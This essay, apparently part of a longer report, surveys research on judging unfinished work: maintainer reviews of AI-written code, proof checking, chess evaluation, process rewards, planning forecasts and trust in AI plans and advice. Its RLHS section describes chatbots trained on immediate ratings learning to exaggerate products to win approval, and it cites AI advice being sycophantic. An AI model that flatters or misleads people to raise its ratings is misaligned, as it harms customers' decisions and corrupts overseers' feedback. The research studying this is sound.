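Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the original reviews and METR's, rather than from noise in the reviewers. The original authors could answer questions and revise their work before the merge, but nobody could do so during METR's reviews. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over the years. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, and some may have recognised a change that was already in their program, both of which should have made them more lenient.

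The maintainers seem to have disagreed mostly about the final corrections. METR also asked them how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. A maintainer who rejects a change at 90% and one who accepts it at 95% hardly disagree about its progress, but they make opposite decisions. Someone who rewards an AI system based on a single maintainer's yes or no therefore ignores the estimate of progress, which is the more stable part of the judgment.

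The 296 AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all since superseded. Of those changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. After adjusting for how maintainers judged the human changes, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long, badly styled or out of line with the project's conventions. METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt and received no feedback.

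METR's adjustment divides the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. This corrects for good changes the maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad changes they wrongly accept, which make weak work look better. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 15% of bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% would then mean that only 36% of the changes were good, rather than 50%, since 0.36 × 0.68 + 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.34.

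The maintainers' judgments matched the test results much more closely for failures. The other 31 AI-written changes had failed the tests. They covered 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of those problems. METR didn't choose these changes at random, but the result resembles grant review, where reviewers agree more about weak applications than about strong ones.

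A merge shows only that a maintainer approved the change. When a maintainer rejects working code because it is too long or unconventional, she is forecasting that it will take more work to maintain, and she may well be right. METR's design can't test that forecast. A test would require putting both the accepted and the rejected changes into copies of the program, hiring developers to extend each copy, and recording their hours, as Simula did.

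## Proof steps and the sense of being close to a solution

A maintainer who judges a change has to guess what people will later want from the program. Mathematics doesn't have that uncertainty, because the goal is fixed and everything needed to check a step is usually on the page. But even when a step is easy to check, its value can be hard to judge.

For example, prove that n⁴ + 4 is never prime if n is a whole number greater than 1. (For n = 2 it is 20, and for n = 3 it is 85.) A student might begin by writing it as (n²)² + 2², a sum of two squares. This is correct and tidy, but school algebra has no rule for factoring a sum of two squares, so the student is no nearer to a proof. A second student adds 4n² and immediately subtracts it again, which looks pointless because it only makes the expression longer. But the longer expression can be factored:

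n⁴ + 4 = (n⁴ + 4n² + 4) − 4n² = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

The smaller factor equals (n − 1)² + 1, which is at least 2, so the number isn't prime. A third student subtracts 4n² first and then adds it back. This looks almost the same but gives (n² − 2)² + (2n)², another sum of two squares.

Anyone who can multiply out brackets can confirm that all three students' work is correct so far. Seeing that only the second student is close to finishing requires looking ahead. How close a student is also depends on who continues the proof, since a mathematician could factor the first student's sum of two squares using complex numbers and finish from there.

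### Judging whether a proof is valid

The validity of a proof step is easier to judge because a reader can check it using only what came before. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, as you would expect if they were checking whether each line followed from the last. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, which left them a smaller share for the words that usually express the logic.

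| Proof | Mathematicians who called it valid (of 12) | Students who called it valid (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes. One of these proofs assumed that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it was supposed to prove. The students rejected the three proofs 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On the other three proofs, two mathematicians picked at random would have agreed slightly less than half the time. If each of those proofs had one right verdict, at most 20 of the mathematicians' 36 verdicts could have been right.

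Most of this disagreement seems to concern how much a proof should explain. Proof 3 goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". That is true because 3 is prime, but the same step would fail for 4, since 2 × 2 is a multiple of 4 and 2 isn't. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, earlier showed the same proof to eight mathematicians. All eight noticed that a standard theorem would fill the gap, but didn't know whether the student was allowed to assume it. Five eventually rejected the proof, all with some reservations.

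Oversight probably doesn't explain such disagreement. In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians about one argument from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. People who accepted it usually kept their view after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they hadn't simply missed the problem. Those who rejected it were more confident, but that doesn't show that their standards were the right ones.

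Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) disputes this in *Mathematical proof*, arguing that the data don't rule out an objective standard of what counts as a proof. His objection has some force, because people can share a standard and still disagree about how much detail a particular reader needs. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed the arguments to a student or a colleague.

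Mathematicians also disagree about fewer kinds of argument than the split votes suggest. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about the more typical ones but disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They also recognised that many colleagues might not share their verdicts on those two. Someone hiring mathematicians to check proofs can therefore expect them to catch clear errors in short arguments, and can reduce the remaining disagreement by stating which theorems an author may use without proof.

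Checking validity still involves some guesswork. The mathematicians in Weber's study read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but proved only 15 of those more or less rigorously. They accepted 33 after an informal argument and 19 after trying examples, and in two cases a single example was enough. For instance, one mathematician checked a claim about even powers of 3 by working out that 3² + 1 = 10, which fitted, and then moved on. The claim was true, and proving every line of a journal article in full would take too long to be practical.

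Questions about a proof's other qualities produced more varied results. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about the beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness of one proof. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, by Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of the same statement, and their agreement about which explained it better was extremely high. Comparing proofs may be easier than rating one alone, because a strict judge and a generous one can still put two proofs in the same order. But the studies also used different proofs and asked about different qualities, so the method may not fully explain the difference in agreement.

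All of these readers saw complete arguments. When a proof is half written, its writer and a supervisor reading it have to judge whether the rest will follow.

### What solvers feel before they find the answer

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe studied how well people can sense that they are getting close to a solution. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, compared routine problems, such as multiplying out brackets or solving three equations, with insight problems, which seem to need one sudden idea. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60. The solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

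In their second experiment, university students first discarded any problem they could answer at once. They then ranked five algebra problems by how likely they were to solve each in four minutes, estimated the chances, and tried them. They did the same with five insight problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared the rankings with the results using gamma, which is calculated from pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem:

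gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs not tied)

The table converts gamma into the share of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Algebra | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Problems students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Pairs ordered correctly by the student's own ranking | 70% | 54% |
| Pairs ordered correctly by how many students solved each problem | 80% | 89% |

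Students predicted fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but their rankings of the insight problems were not significantly better than guessing. They were overconfident about both kinds, though the evidence that they were more overconfident about insight problems is weak, as Metcalfe and Wiebe acknowledge. The figures cover only 48 of the 73 students, because the analysis could include only students who had solved at least one problem of each kind and failed at least one. This excluded 21 students who had solved none of one kind, so overconfidence in the full group may well have been greater.

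The last row of the table shows that it was possible to predict who would solve the insight problems. Some problems were harder for everyone, and the students couldn't tell which. (Each student's own result counts towards the last row, but makes up only about 2% of it.) Someone planning a piece of work may therefore learn more from how often others have managed something similar than from how manageable it feels, though this doesn't help with a problem nobody has tried before.

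Every 15 seconds while they worked, the students also marked how close they felt to the answer on a line from "cold" to "hot". On algebra problems they went on to solve, these ratings rose gradually over the last minute. On insight problems, the ratings hardly rose until the students found the answer. The same difference between insight problems and routine multi-step problems appeared in an earlier experiment with 26 volunteers, 19 of whom gave usable ratings.

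Low warmth just before a solution can be accurate. Suppose the key idea is equally likely to come at any moment, and a student has a 34% chance of having it within four minutes. If it hasn't come after two minutes, the chance of having it in the remaining two is only 19%. The student has made no progress that the ratings could have detected, and the value of the position has fallen because less time remains. The second student in the n⁴ + 4 problem might have felt cold until adding 4n².

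A growing sense of being close to a solution can be a sign that the answer will be wrong. In a 1986 experiment by Metcalfe, which Metcalfe and Wiebe summarise, people rated how close they felt to a solution every ten seconds on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the problems they solved correctly, the rating rose by no more than one point before the answer. It rose more gradually before wrong answers. If half of all answers were wrong, and half of the wrong ones followed a rise of more than one point, only 31% of the answers after such a rise would be correct, compared with 61% of the others.

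One of the insight problems shows how someone could approach a wrong answer step by step. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. A solver may count a gain of $10, a loss of $10 when the man buys the horse back and another gain of $10, and feel closer to the answer with each transaction. But the man paid $140 and received $160, so he made $20. Metcalfe and Wiebe thought the gradual rise in this feeling before errors might come from the way people settle on an answer rather than the way they solve problems.

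These findings don't justify distrusting every feeling of progress, because on routine problems warmth rose as the solver approached a correct answer. But Metcalfe and Wiebe compared only correctly solved problems, so they didn't test whether rising warmth distinguishes success from failure. Later experiments have given mixed results on whether warmth differs between solutions found with and without insight. People also often can't tell which kind of problem they face. Metcalfe and Wiebe had no firm definition of an insight problem beforehand and proposed defining one by its warmth ratings, which helps only after someone has solved the problem.

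### Chess positions

Chess players also judge unfinished work, and researchers can check those judgments unusually well because a player sees the whole position, the game soon ends, and modern chess programs are far stronger than any human. If people can learn to judge the value of intermediate steps anywhere, they should be able to in chess, because they can play thousands of games under the same rules and quickly learn the results.

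The result of a game is a poor measure of the positions in it, however, because the stronger player often wins from a bad one. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points lower is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half, even when an engine evaluates the starting position as equal. Collecting more games doesn't separate the effect of the position from the strength of the player, because strong players reach bad positions less often. The players who are far behind in a large sample are therefore weaker than average, and their losses partly reflect their weakness.

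Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* avoids this by judging players by their moves instead of their results. It uses deep engine searches to evaluate the available moves, then measures how far the player's choice falls short of the best one. If the best move is worth 0.40 pawns to White and White plays a move worth 0.10, that move loses 0.30 pawns. The smallest possible loss is zero, because the engine's evaluation already assumes that both sides will play well. A brilliant move therefore counts as no progress by this measure, although it may greatly improve the chances of a person who would probably have missed it.

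Regan and Haworth's formulas describe a player by two main numbers. Sensitivity reflects how small a difference between moves the player notices, and consistency reflects how reliably the player avoids much worse moves. They fitted these numbers to large sets of tournament games and found that they changed smoothly with Elo rating. So higher-rated players choose better moves by a standard that doesn't depend on who won. This is only indirect evidence that they can judge a position's value just by looking at it, because during a game they also have time to work out what each move leads to.

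Engines are an imperfect standard too. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* gives ten older programs' evaluations of one position from Emanuel Lasker's 1914 win against José Raúl Capablanca. Each program searched 12 half-moves ahead. The evaluations ranged from 0.35 pawns in Black's favour to 0.20 in White's, with five favouring White, four favouring Black and one exactly level. A difference of half a pawn hardly matters when one side has an extra queen, but when researchers test whether a master can recognise a slight advantage, the result may depend on the engine they choose. Newer engines are much stronger, so their evaluations should be more trustworthy, but they still assume stronger play than any human can manage.

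Writers who comment on chess games grade positions with seven symbols, from "White is winning" through "equal" to "Black is winning". They can also decline to pick a grade, using one symbol for an unclear position and another for a position where one side has compensation for lost pieces. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, a paper on adjusting how chess programs evaluate positions, leaves out positions with these two marks because writers use them inconsistently. That makes sense for improving a program, but a study of human accuracy that did the same would exclude many of the positions that experts find hardest to judge, and make the experts look more accurate than they are.

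### How developers score steps in mathematics

No established engine can value a language model's half-finished solution to a mathematics problem, so developers get scores for the steps in two main ways. One is to have people label them, as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K, the 2023 set of about 800,000 step labels described earlier. Their labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. In the n⁴ + 4 problem, a labeler would probably mark writing the expression as a sum of two squares as neutral. Adding and subtracting 4n² might get a positive label from someone who foresees the factoring and a neutral one from someone who doesn't.

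The sampling method replaces the labeler's forecast with trials. Developers have a model continue from the same point many times and count how often it succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts that start just before a step and in 6 of 8 that start just after it. The estimated value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the step's estimated progress is +0.50.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success were 0.50 both before and after the step, an apparent gain of at least 0.50 would still occur about 4% of the time. One such error would do little harm, but a developer who scored 100,000 useless steps this way would reward nearly 4,000 of them as major advances. With 64 attempts before and after the step and the same observed success rates, the 95% interval for the progress would run from about 0.35 to 0.65. That takes eight times as much computing, and a long solution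 may have dozens of steps.

The next table uses invented counts to show how labels and sampling can differ. The weaker solver knows only school algebra, and the stronger one can finish the proof from any point in it.

| Step | Likely human label | Weaker solver, before → after | Stronger solver, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write n⁴ + 4 as a sum of two squares | Neutral | 2 of 8 → 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 → 8 of 8 |
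| Add and subtract 4n² | Positive or neutral | 2 of 8 → 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 → 8 of 8 |
| Copy a sign wrongly, in a way that is easy to spot | Negative | 6 of 8 → 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 → 8 of 8 |

The wrong sign is an error whoever continues the solution, so the step is labeled incorrect. The sampled value depends on how much the error hurts a particular solver, which may be very little if the solver notices and corrects it. A correct step can also lower the sampled value by leading a weak solver into algebra that it can't handle. Neither score is wrong in these cases. A teacher correcting homework needs the label, while someone deciding which half-finished solution to give the weaker solver needs the sampled value.

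*ToolComp* (2025) uses human labels as scores, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses a model's chance of success. The two kinds of score can differ outside mathematics too. A person might mark a web-browsing agent's wrong click as bad, but sampling would show almost no drop in the agent's chance of success if it can go straight back.

Sampling also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Many mathematics problems have a numerical answer that a program can check, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning or luck. If a question has only two possible answers, random guessing gives even a hopeless half-solution a value of 0.50. A proof problem states its conclusion at the start, so there is no final answer to check. The developer needs either a proof in a formal language that software can check line by line, or a judge who reads the finished proof. Using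 a judge brings back the disagreements about validity, and a lenient judge will count some failed proofs as successes.

Sampled values also go out of date as the solver improves. After further training, the weaker solver might succeed in 7 of 8 attempts before the step that adds and subtracts 4n², and in all 8 after it. The progress from that step would then be 0.125 instead of 0.50, although a label calling it correct and helpful would still be true. Developers who kept using the old counts would reward the model too much for that step.

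Researchers could test how well people foresee the value of a step by asking labelers to judge it before seeing the answer or the rest of the solution, then using sampling to compare those judgments with the change in a particular solver's success rate. This would measure the labelers' foresight directly, which neither a finished proof nor the result of a single chess game can do. The labelers would first need to watch that solver attempt other problems, because otherwise they would have to guess what it can do.

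## Plans and advice judged before they are followed

A labeler who scores a model's proof steps has to guess what the model can do next. People who plan their own work should find it easier to predict what comes next, because they know who will continue the work and can remember how similar work went. A plan's value depends partly on how long it will take, since even an excellent design is worth little if it is finished after the money runs out.

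### When students thought they would finish

People usually underestimate how long their own plans will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Someone who commits it believes that a project will finish on time despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared students' predicted completion dates with their actual ones. Its first study asked 37 psychology students who were close to completing an honours thesis for three estimates of their submission date: a best estimate, one assuming everything went as well as possible, and one assuming everything went as badly as possible.

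| Estimate | Predicted days | Average miss (days) | Students who finished by then | Correlation with actual days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 28.2 | 11% | 0.73 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 22.6 | 30% | 0.77 |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 23.2 | 49% | 0.72 |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date.

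The estimates were still informative. A correlation of 0.77 means that, of two students, the one who predicted the later date would finish later about 78% of the time (if the times are roughly normally distributed). The course coordinator could guess fairly well who would submit first, but shouldn't have booked examiners for the dates students predicted. Multiplying every best estimate by 55.5 / 33.9 = 1.64 would correct the average but make many good forecasts worse, because a cluster of students missed by less than ten days while others submitted extremely late. The worst-case estimates were closer to the truth on average, but the typical miss was no smaller, because more students now finished earlier than they had predicted.

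Another 104 students showed the same bias with short, familiar tasks that they intended to do within a week. Their academic projects took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students felt 74% sure of meeting their academic predictions and 70% sure of meeting the others, but met only 37% and 43% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, so they probably weren't just trying to look industrious. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites several studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

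Deadlines predicted the finishing times better than the students did. For the 62 academic projects with an outside deadline, the deadline correlated at 0.82 with finishing times but at only 0.23 with the students' predictions. The students expected to finish a week early but finished about two days early.

When Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish, about 71% of their thoughts described how the work would go. Only 3% concerned possible obstacles, and 1% concerned past problems. The researchers also tested whether considering past assignments would improve predictions for a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Students stopped underestimating how long they would take, on average, only if they both recalled past assignments and described how this one might end up finishing at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days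 and took 7.0, while a control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The exercise didn't make individual predictions more accurate, however, as the average miss was 1.9 days with it and 1.8 without it.

The students' past record, as they remembered it, would have been a poor guide anyway. They remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which would have meant 5.7 days for the one-week assignment and 12.7 for the two-week one. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days. They may have remembered badly, or an hour at a computer for course credit may have been unlike their other assignments. A planner who uses past cases has to choose ones that are similar to the current task.

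Outsiders weren't more accurate either. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when members of the control group would finish, and gave them those students' plans, past finishing times or both. The observers thought of more obstacles and predicted an average of 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long, while the students' own predictions were 1.3 days too short. The observers' predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.51 to 0.64, much like the students' own at 0.60. But three observers of the same student agreed with one another no more than they would by chance, so most of the correlation probably came from knowing whether the student had one week or two.

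### How much time AI saves programmers

Predicting how long a task will take is easier than predicting how much time a tool will save. Predicting the saving means comparing two ways of doing the same task, only one of which will happen, so it resembles a judgment of progress. METR, which later asked maintainers to review merged code, tested both kinds of forecast in a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers.

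In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded. The next table shows the forecasts and the result for tasks that would take 100 minutes without AI.

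| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 62 |
| The developers, in advance | 76 |
| The developers, after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but the developers took longer with it. After weeks of using it, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. However, they could tell which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder before they were randomly assigned. Adjusting for these forecasts reduced the slowdown to 19%.

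The developers probably couldn't have learned much about the effect from experience. Each did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks took anything from minutes to hours. If the standard deviation of the times was as large as their average, the difference between a single developer's two averages would have a standard error of about 50% of the average time, too large to reveal a 19% slowdown. The developers could, however, feel the change in how they worked. They spent less time writing code and more time giving instructions, waiting and checking output. Some found this less tiring, and it is easy to mistake less tiring work for faster work.

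The 19% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and out of date. Becker and colleagues stress that the developers knew their projects unusually well, and that AI might help more on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

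METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest, she would save 15% overall. But if she withholds those three, the trial will measure no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, so the recorded times are doubtful too.

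Withholding tasks biases the result only if developers have some idea where AI will help. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% time saving on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers may therefore have had some foresight about individual tasks. But the difference of six percentage points is small compared with METR's narrower interval, which spans 24.

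More recent estimates of the effect are much larger, though they depend on strong assumptions. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and the first METR trial gives some reason to doubt this. Developers using AI took 19% longer but wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast. A manager counting lines per hour worked would therefore have recorded a gain of roughly 24% (1.47 / 1.19), although the work had slowed down. Padding on that scale can't explain an eightfold rise.

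### Checking an AI agent's plan

When an AI agent will do the work, the person reading its plan needs to know what the agent does with each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model since superseded. It wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both and some could do neither.

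The table covers the 63 people who could do neither. The researchers had graded three of the plans as flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct result.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
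| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so they could barely tell the two apart by reading them. Across all participants, trust correlated with plan quality at only 0.056. The flawed plans all concerned money or repairs, which participants saw as riskier and so should have judged more carefully. The plans' clear structure may have made them seem plausible, according to He and colleagues. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and that there was nothing to improve.

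Participants could have found the flaw in the currency plan by reading it. One step contained two transactions, but the agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it left one out. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have foreseen that from the plan. The credit card plan was flawed but still worked 78% of the time, so participants who trusted it misjudged its quality but were mostly right about the result.

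For the same reason, expert grades of the plans were only a partial guide to success. Experts could identify plans that were almost certain to fail, since those with the two lowest grades out of five led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time. But plans with the top grade succeeded only slightly more often than those with a grade of 3 or 4 (67% compared with 59%).

When people edited plans that were already correct, the average grade of each plan fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not intervene later. Editing improved the plan for the currency task, but only 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded. Correcting the agent during the work helped more with the trip task, raising the success rate from 6% to 23%, because people could then see the wrong itinerary. Averaged over the six tasks, no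 form of involvement significantly changed the results.

Six tasks can't show how often people miss flaws in plans generally, and newer agents would probably be much better at setting an alarm or exchanging currency. But even with a better plan, a reader can't inspect decisions the agent hasn't made yet, as the trip to Japan illustrates. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent do a trial run in a simulation, so that people can see the result before deciding what to change.

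### Advice rated before and after its consequences

Advice is also hard to judge because the adviser influences what the judge expects to happen. A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy will rate the conversation by how good the purchase seems at the time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings with ones people gave after learning how the purchase turned out.

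Their argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. When people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, the rating works as an approval reward. It depends on what the customer believes at that point:

expected value to the customer = Σ (believed probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose a television is worth 0.8 to a customer if it has the 8K screen she needs and −1 if it doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that the television has an 8K screen, but the chatbot praises it so warmly that she believes the chance is 95%. She expects a value of 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71 and gives the chatbot a high rating. The true expected value is 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.64. Training on her rating rewards the chatbot for making her more optimistic, whether or not the television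 is any good.

In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model simulates what the customer does and what follows, and the judge sees this before rating. The simulation can be wrong. If it puts the chance of an 8K screen at 40%, the expected value is −0.28, which still counts against the purchase, but at 70% it would be +0.26 and the judge would approve a bad recommendation. The simulation is still useful for training because it doesn't take the chatbot's sales talk as input, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by exaggerating.

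Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in both ways, using a larger language model to play the customers and judges. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products with hidden features and had to meet a given requirement. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used the one trained with hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. After the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and the buyers could return the product.

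| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when $1,600 would have been enough scores 0.8.

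Immediate ratings did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. The difference was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14, while the difference of 0.59 in true value was more than five times its standard error. Immediate ratings correlated with true value among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly among those who used the other, so people's foresight depended on which chatbot advised them. The hindsight-trained chatbot's honesty gave people accurate beliefs about the product, so their satisfaction was some guide to whether they had chosen well.

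The experiment made hindsight unusually informative, though. Participants learned within minutes whether the product met the requirement, which largely determines the measure of true value. Advice about a career may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then other events will have affected the result. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable product had no reason to change their rating. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of more complicated decisions.

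### Personal advice and later well-being

Researchers can also let people act on advice in their own lives and measure how they are doing weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants talked to GPT-4o, since superseded, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later reported following its advice.

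The summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. People seldom follow advice they think is useless, so the 75% who said they followed it probably thought it was useful. If those judgments had been good forecasts of well-being, one might expect at least a small improvement.

However, the result is better evidence against large benefits than against any benefit, because the trial could have missed a small improvement. If half the participants had received advice and half had not, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. A sensible suggestion about sleep or a job application could easily help by less than that. It could also help with that problem without changing how satisfied someone is with life in general.

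Whether people follow AI advice depends partly on its content. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This gives people some protection against obvious nonsense. But although readers can judge a justification by reading it, a persuasive one can accompany advice that doesn't work. *Tailored to you* also describes a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, in which advice from several AI models was more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree with the person asking) than advice from people online.

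Longer use doesn't clearly help either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI system for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had discussed emotional issues would have worse emotional health about 52% of the time. Both groups used the AI system, so this comparison can't show whether either would have done better without it.

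## Fluency, confidence and polish as misleading cues

A clear layout may have helped persuade people to trust an AI agent's flawed plans. Similarly, mathematical complexity seems to have attracted research experts to losing ideas, and warm praise made shoppers overrate a chatbot's bad advice. Psychologists explain many such errors by processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes something in.

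### From easy reading to approval

Suppose a manager reads two proposals that contain the same plan for speeding up a slow database. One has short sentences and a tidy diagram, while the other is long and clumsy. The tidy proposal is easier to read. Familiar things are also easy to read, so the manager may mistake this ease for familiarity with the plan. Familiar claims are often true, so she begins to think the plan is sound. She may also take the ease directly as evidence of quality, a habit that *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* describes in audiences. Finally, people tend to check things that give them trouble. Nothing in the tidy proposal does, so she approves it without asking whether the plan would slow down other parts of the system.

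This isn't foolish, since people who write clearly often understand their subject. How much a cue is worth depends on how much more often it accompanies good work than bad:

odds that polished work is good = odds before seeing it × (share of good work that is polished / share of bad work that is polished)

In the next table, half of all proposals are good.

| Who polishes | Good proposals polished | Bad proposals polished | Chance that a polished proposal is good |
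|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people who know the subject | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Nearly everyone, because a language model does it | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Mostly people with weak proposals to sell | 70% | 90% | 44% |

A manager who learned to trust polish in the first situation will be overconfident about nearly every proposal in the second. In the third situation, she should prefer an unpolished proposal, which has a 75% chance of being good.

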